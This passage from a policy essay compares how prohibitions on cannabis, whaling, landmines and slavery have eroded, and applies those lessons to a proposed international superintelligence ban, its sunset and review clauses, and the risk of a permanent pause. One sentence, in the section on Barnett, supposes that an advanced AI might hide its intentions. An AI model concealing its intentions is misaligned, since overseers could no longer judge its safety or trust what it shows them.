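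Cannabis legalization spread quickly. Transform, a British group that campaigns for legal regulation, counts six jurisdictions with legal cannabis in 2015. By December 2025, Canada, Uruguay and 28 US jurisdictions allowed production and sale for non-medical use, according to UNODC's *Cannabis legalization and regulations*.

Germany went less far in April 2024. It dropped its plan for nationwide licensed shops, largely because of EU law, and instead let adults possess small amounts of cannabis, grow three plants and join non-profit growing clubs. The first official evaluation, in September 2025, found no surge in use and a decline among young people, according to Business of Cannabis. After a second report in April 2026, conservative ministers called for a rethink (Hallam 2026, *Germany*). A study listed by UKE, Hamburg's university hospital, found that more people were entering hospital for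 cannabis-related problems. The final evaluation is due in 2028.

### Japan's whales and Europe's landmines

After the whaling commission suspended commercial hunting, Japan kept killing whales under permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. In September 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019, and its whalers sailed the next day.

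Japan's withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission probably saved whales in the short run. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and kept to its own waters, and its yearly catch fell from more than 600 to about 300. It has since started hunting fin whales, a larger species, and has not rejoined the commission.

The withdrawals from the mine ban treaty were a more serious setback. In spring 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced that they would leave, because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined and was using mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. The treaty requires six months' notice, and all five had left by late February 2026. About 160 members remain.

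The mine ban treaty forbids reservations, so a country that wanted mines for one border had to leave altogether. A member at war cannot leave until the war ends. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and several members objected.

### Rescheduling cannabis in the United States

American federal law has drug schedules separate from the treaties' lists. Cannabis has been in Schedule I, the strictest, since 1970. On 23 April 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, moved some of it to Schedule III, which includes ketamine. The order covers medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration and products under a state medical licence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Places FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and Products Containing Marijuana* (2026). Recreational cannabis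 remains in Schedule I.

Blanche used a power meant for carrying out US obligations under the 1961 convention, so the government could present a looser rule as compliance with the treaty. This is a major advantage of redefining a prohibition over openly breaching it.

A hearing on rescheduling the rest of cannabis began on 29 June. Opponents asked to reopen it after a federal watchdog criticised the scheduling process, but the judge refused (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). The parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November, but the judge had not yet made a recommendation (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026).

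The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) is deciding which medical marijuana sellers qualify under the April order. By late October it had approved more than 900 in seven states but rejected others in at least six states and Washington, D.C. (Angell, 2026, *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*). Some cannabis companies are suing over the restrictions that came with the change (Angell, 2026, *DEA Pushes Back Against Marijuana Businesses' Legal Challenges To New Rescheduling Rules*).

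### Caulkins's comparison of prohibitions

Most research on relaxing bans concerns drugs and alcohol. In *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, Caulkins (2025), who studies illegal markets at Carnegie Mellon University, compares these two with gambling, prostitution, counterfeit goods, fireworks, raw milk, surrogacy and other cases, and rejects six common beliefs.

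| Belief | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Legalisation is a single option | Some places allow only home growing or non-profit clubs, and Quebec bans cannabis vapes |
| Decriminalising use is halfway to legalisation | Arrests may fall by more than half, but criminals still supply the market and may sell more |
| Violent organised crime runs illegal markets | Counterfeiting is one of the largest and produces little violence |
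| Legalisation changes little except the arrests | Sports betting moved onto phones, with many new kinds of bet |
| Prohibitions almost always fail | American fireworks bans seem to have reduced eye injuries without a large illegal market |
| Bans always make drugs stronger | Cannabis seized before 2000 never averaged above 5 per cent THC, its main intoxicant; legal shops often sell it above 20 per cent |

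Caulkins found that bans weaken through new legislation, popular votes and court rulings, or because the authorities can't or won't enforce them. Places that relax one ban do not always relax others. American states that legalised cannabis early also tended to allow assisted suicide, but California, an early legaliser of cannabis, has kept its ban on sports betting. Places can also restore a ban they have relaxed. Oregon decriminalised possession of hard drugs in 2021 and later made it a crime again.

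The comparison is good evidence against generalizations about prohibitions, since a single counterexample can refute one. It does not estimate how often prohibitions fail, and most of its cases are national or state laws. The surrogacy case is the most relevant to AI, because people whose countries forbid surrogacy travel to places where it is legal. AI developers could do the same if some countries stayed outside a ban.

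### Why governments change their minds

Growing demand and profitable businesses help explain the change on cannabis. North America had 69.3 million users in 2024, according to Cannabis Business Times' *Cannabis remains most widely used drug worldwide, new report reveals*. Much of the legal industry came after the first state votes, but it then had money for lobbying and lawsuits. Caulkins observes that American legalisation has been friendlier to business than public health experts would like. National pride and the interests of whaling towns probably mattered more in Japan's decision, since the Japanese eat too little whale for demand to explain it.

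The loss of a powerful sponsor also weakened drug prohibition. *The Relationship between Norms and Hegemony* (Sweenie, 2014) argues that American power kept prohibition going long after people began to doubt that it worked. After Colorado and Washington voted to legalise cannabis in 2012, the United States could no longer easily criticise other countries for doing the same. In 2014 a senior State Department official said that the United States would tolerate different national approaches. *The global drug prohibition regime* adds that institutions resist change even when evidence favours another policy, which may be why the treaties' wording has changed so little.

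Evidence that a harm was exaggerated has weakened prohibitions less than reformers hoped. A WHO project concluded in 1995 that traditional coca use appeared harmless, but American threats to cut funding prevented publication of the findings, according to Jelsma. Thirty years later another review reached a similar conclusion, but coca leaf stayed in Schedule I.

Security fears eroded the mine ban much faster. The five European states left within a year of announcing their plans. The evidence that mines injure civilians was as strong as ever, but these states had decided that the danger from Russia was worse.

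### The slave-trade ban has lasted in law

No state today claims a legal right to trade in slaves. International lawyers treat the ban on slavery as a peremptory norm, a rule that binds every state and that no treaty can override, so a state that left the Slavery Convention would not regain the right.

Bans on slavery were less secure while slavery was still a large business. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802 with the support of planters. After the last slave economies in the Americas abolished slavery, no comparable industry remained to lobby for its return. Employers could hire free workers or use indentured labour, though the latter was less honourable. New evidence about the slave trade also tended to make it look worse, and many of the states that joined the United Nations after 1945 were in regions that slave traders had raided.

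Governments have still found ways around the ban on slavery. Colonial authorities called forced labour a tax or public works, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union put millions of prisoners to work. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. But offenders usually deny that what they do is slavery, whereas Canada openly defended its cannabis law.

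A superintelligence ban would begin without most of these protections. Superintelligence would not yet have harmed anyone, the companies that wanted the ban lifted would still exist, and many people would see the ban as a temporary precaution.

### Pressure to lift a superintelligence ban

The ban proposed in the 2025 statement would end once scientists and the public were satisfied, so companies would have a reason to fund research that favours lifting it and to present each advance in safety as sufficient. Some of that research would be valuable, and a permanent ban would be hard to justify if the danger could be removed.

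Every route of erosion could apply:

- A state might join with a reservation for military research.
- It might openly permit a forbidden training run.
- It might give the MIRI draft's twelve months' notice and leave.
- Members might raise the computing limits or grant broad exemptions while still claiming to ban superintelligence.

The drafters could forbid reservations, but the mine treaty suggests that some states would then leave entirely. A narrow exemption like Bolivia's may be reasonable if it keeps a member under inspection. Such an exemption would be much harder to accept if the exempt project could produce superintelligence.

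Japan can still enforce its cannabis ban although Canada has legalised the drug, but a single breach of a superintelligence ban could defeat its purpose everywhere. If there is an independent 1 per cent chance each year that somebody builds a superintelligence, the ban has a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty years without such a failure. At 5 per cent a year, the chance is only 21 per cent. The MIRI draft sets its limits low enough that most illegal training runs would fall well short of superintelligence, which would leave inspectors some room to catch violators in time. That margin would shrink as methods improved.

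A ban could also lose support because it succeeded. After twenty years without a catastrophe, voters might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, even if the ban had prevented one. Governments can compare cannabis use before and after legalisation, as Germany is doing, but they could not safely build a superintelligence to test whether the warnings were right. Accidents with weaker AI might keep people concerned. A long period without accidents would reassure people about the permitted systems, but it would provide little evidence about whether superintelligence was safe.

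### A pause that becomes permanent

Barnett, who opposes delaying AI, fears instead that a delay would last too long. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought this could happen through an explicit ban, repeated extensions of a temporary one, or rules so strict that nobody could satisfy them.

His example of an extended pause is Germany's decision to shut down its older nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The shutdown became part of a complete phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023. But Germany had already legislated a phase-out in 2002 and had postponed it only months before the accident, which weakens the example.

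Other pauses did end. Biologists resumed most of their work with recombined DNA after the Asilomar conference, and in 2017 the US government lifted a 2014 pause on funding for some dangerous virus research. Scientists could write safety rules for that work, but Barnett doubts that anyone could prove an advanced AI safe, since it might hide its intentions. He also expects developers would have far more computing power after a long pause, so capabilities might jump when it ended. Governments that foresaw the jump would hesitate to allow it. He argues that as training became cheaper, keeping the pause in place might require a worldwide police state.

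Demand for AI is much stronger than demand for human cloning ever was, which makes a permanent pause less likely than Barnett fears. His concern about surveillance is harder to dismiss, because the same demand would give governments a reason to monitor more people.

### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators or treaty members renew it. A review clause requires them to reconsider the law by a certain date but leaves it in force if they cannot agree. If a superintelligence treaty required the United States and China to agree on every major decision, either country could end the ban under a sunset clause by refusing to renew it, whereas under a review clause the ban would continue until both agreed to lift it.

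The whaling ban's review clause committed the International Whaling Commission to reconsider its zero catch limit by 1990. In 1994 the commission accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches, but members never agreed on the accompanying inspection rules, and changing the limit required a three-quarters majority. The limit stayed at zero, and Japan eventually left the commission. This supports Barnett's fear, and also suggests that a ban that is too hard to lift may lose members.

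The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had a fixed term and allowed a single extension. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement, though the weapons were as dangerous as before. A ban on superintelligence with an expiry date could lapse in the same way if relations between Washington and Beijing were bad when it came up for renewal. Companies might also stockpile chips and plan their largest training runs for the day after expiry. But a ban can outlast its expiry date if it is renewed, as Congress does each year with its clause on embryo editing.

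As a compromise, the ban on superintelligence itself could continue until members agreed to lift it, while the limits on ordinary training and research, which impose most of the burden, could expire every few years unless members renewed them. Governments would then have to keep justifying the most intrusive rules. But one reluctant power could also block renewal of the limits that make the main ban enforceable, unless a large majority could overrule it. The United States and China would probably not accept that voting rule.
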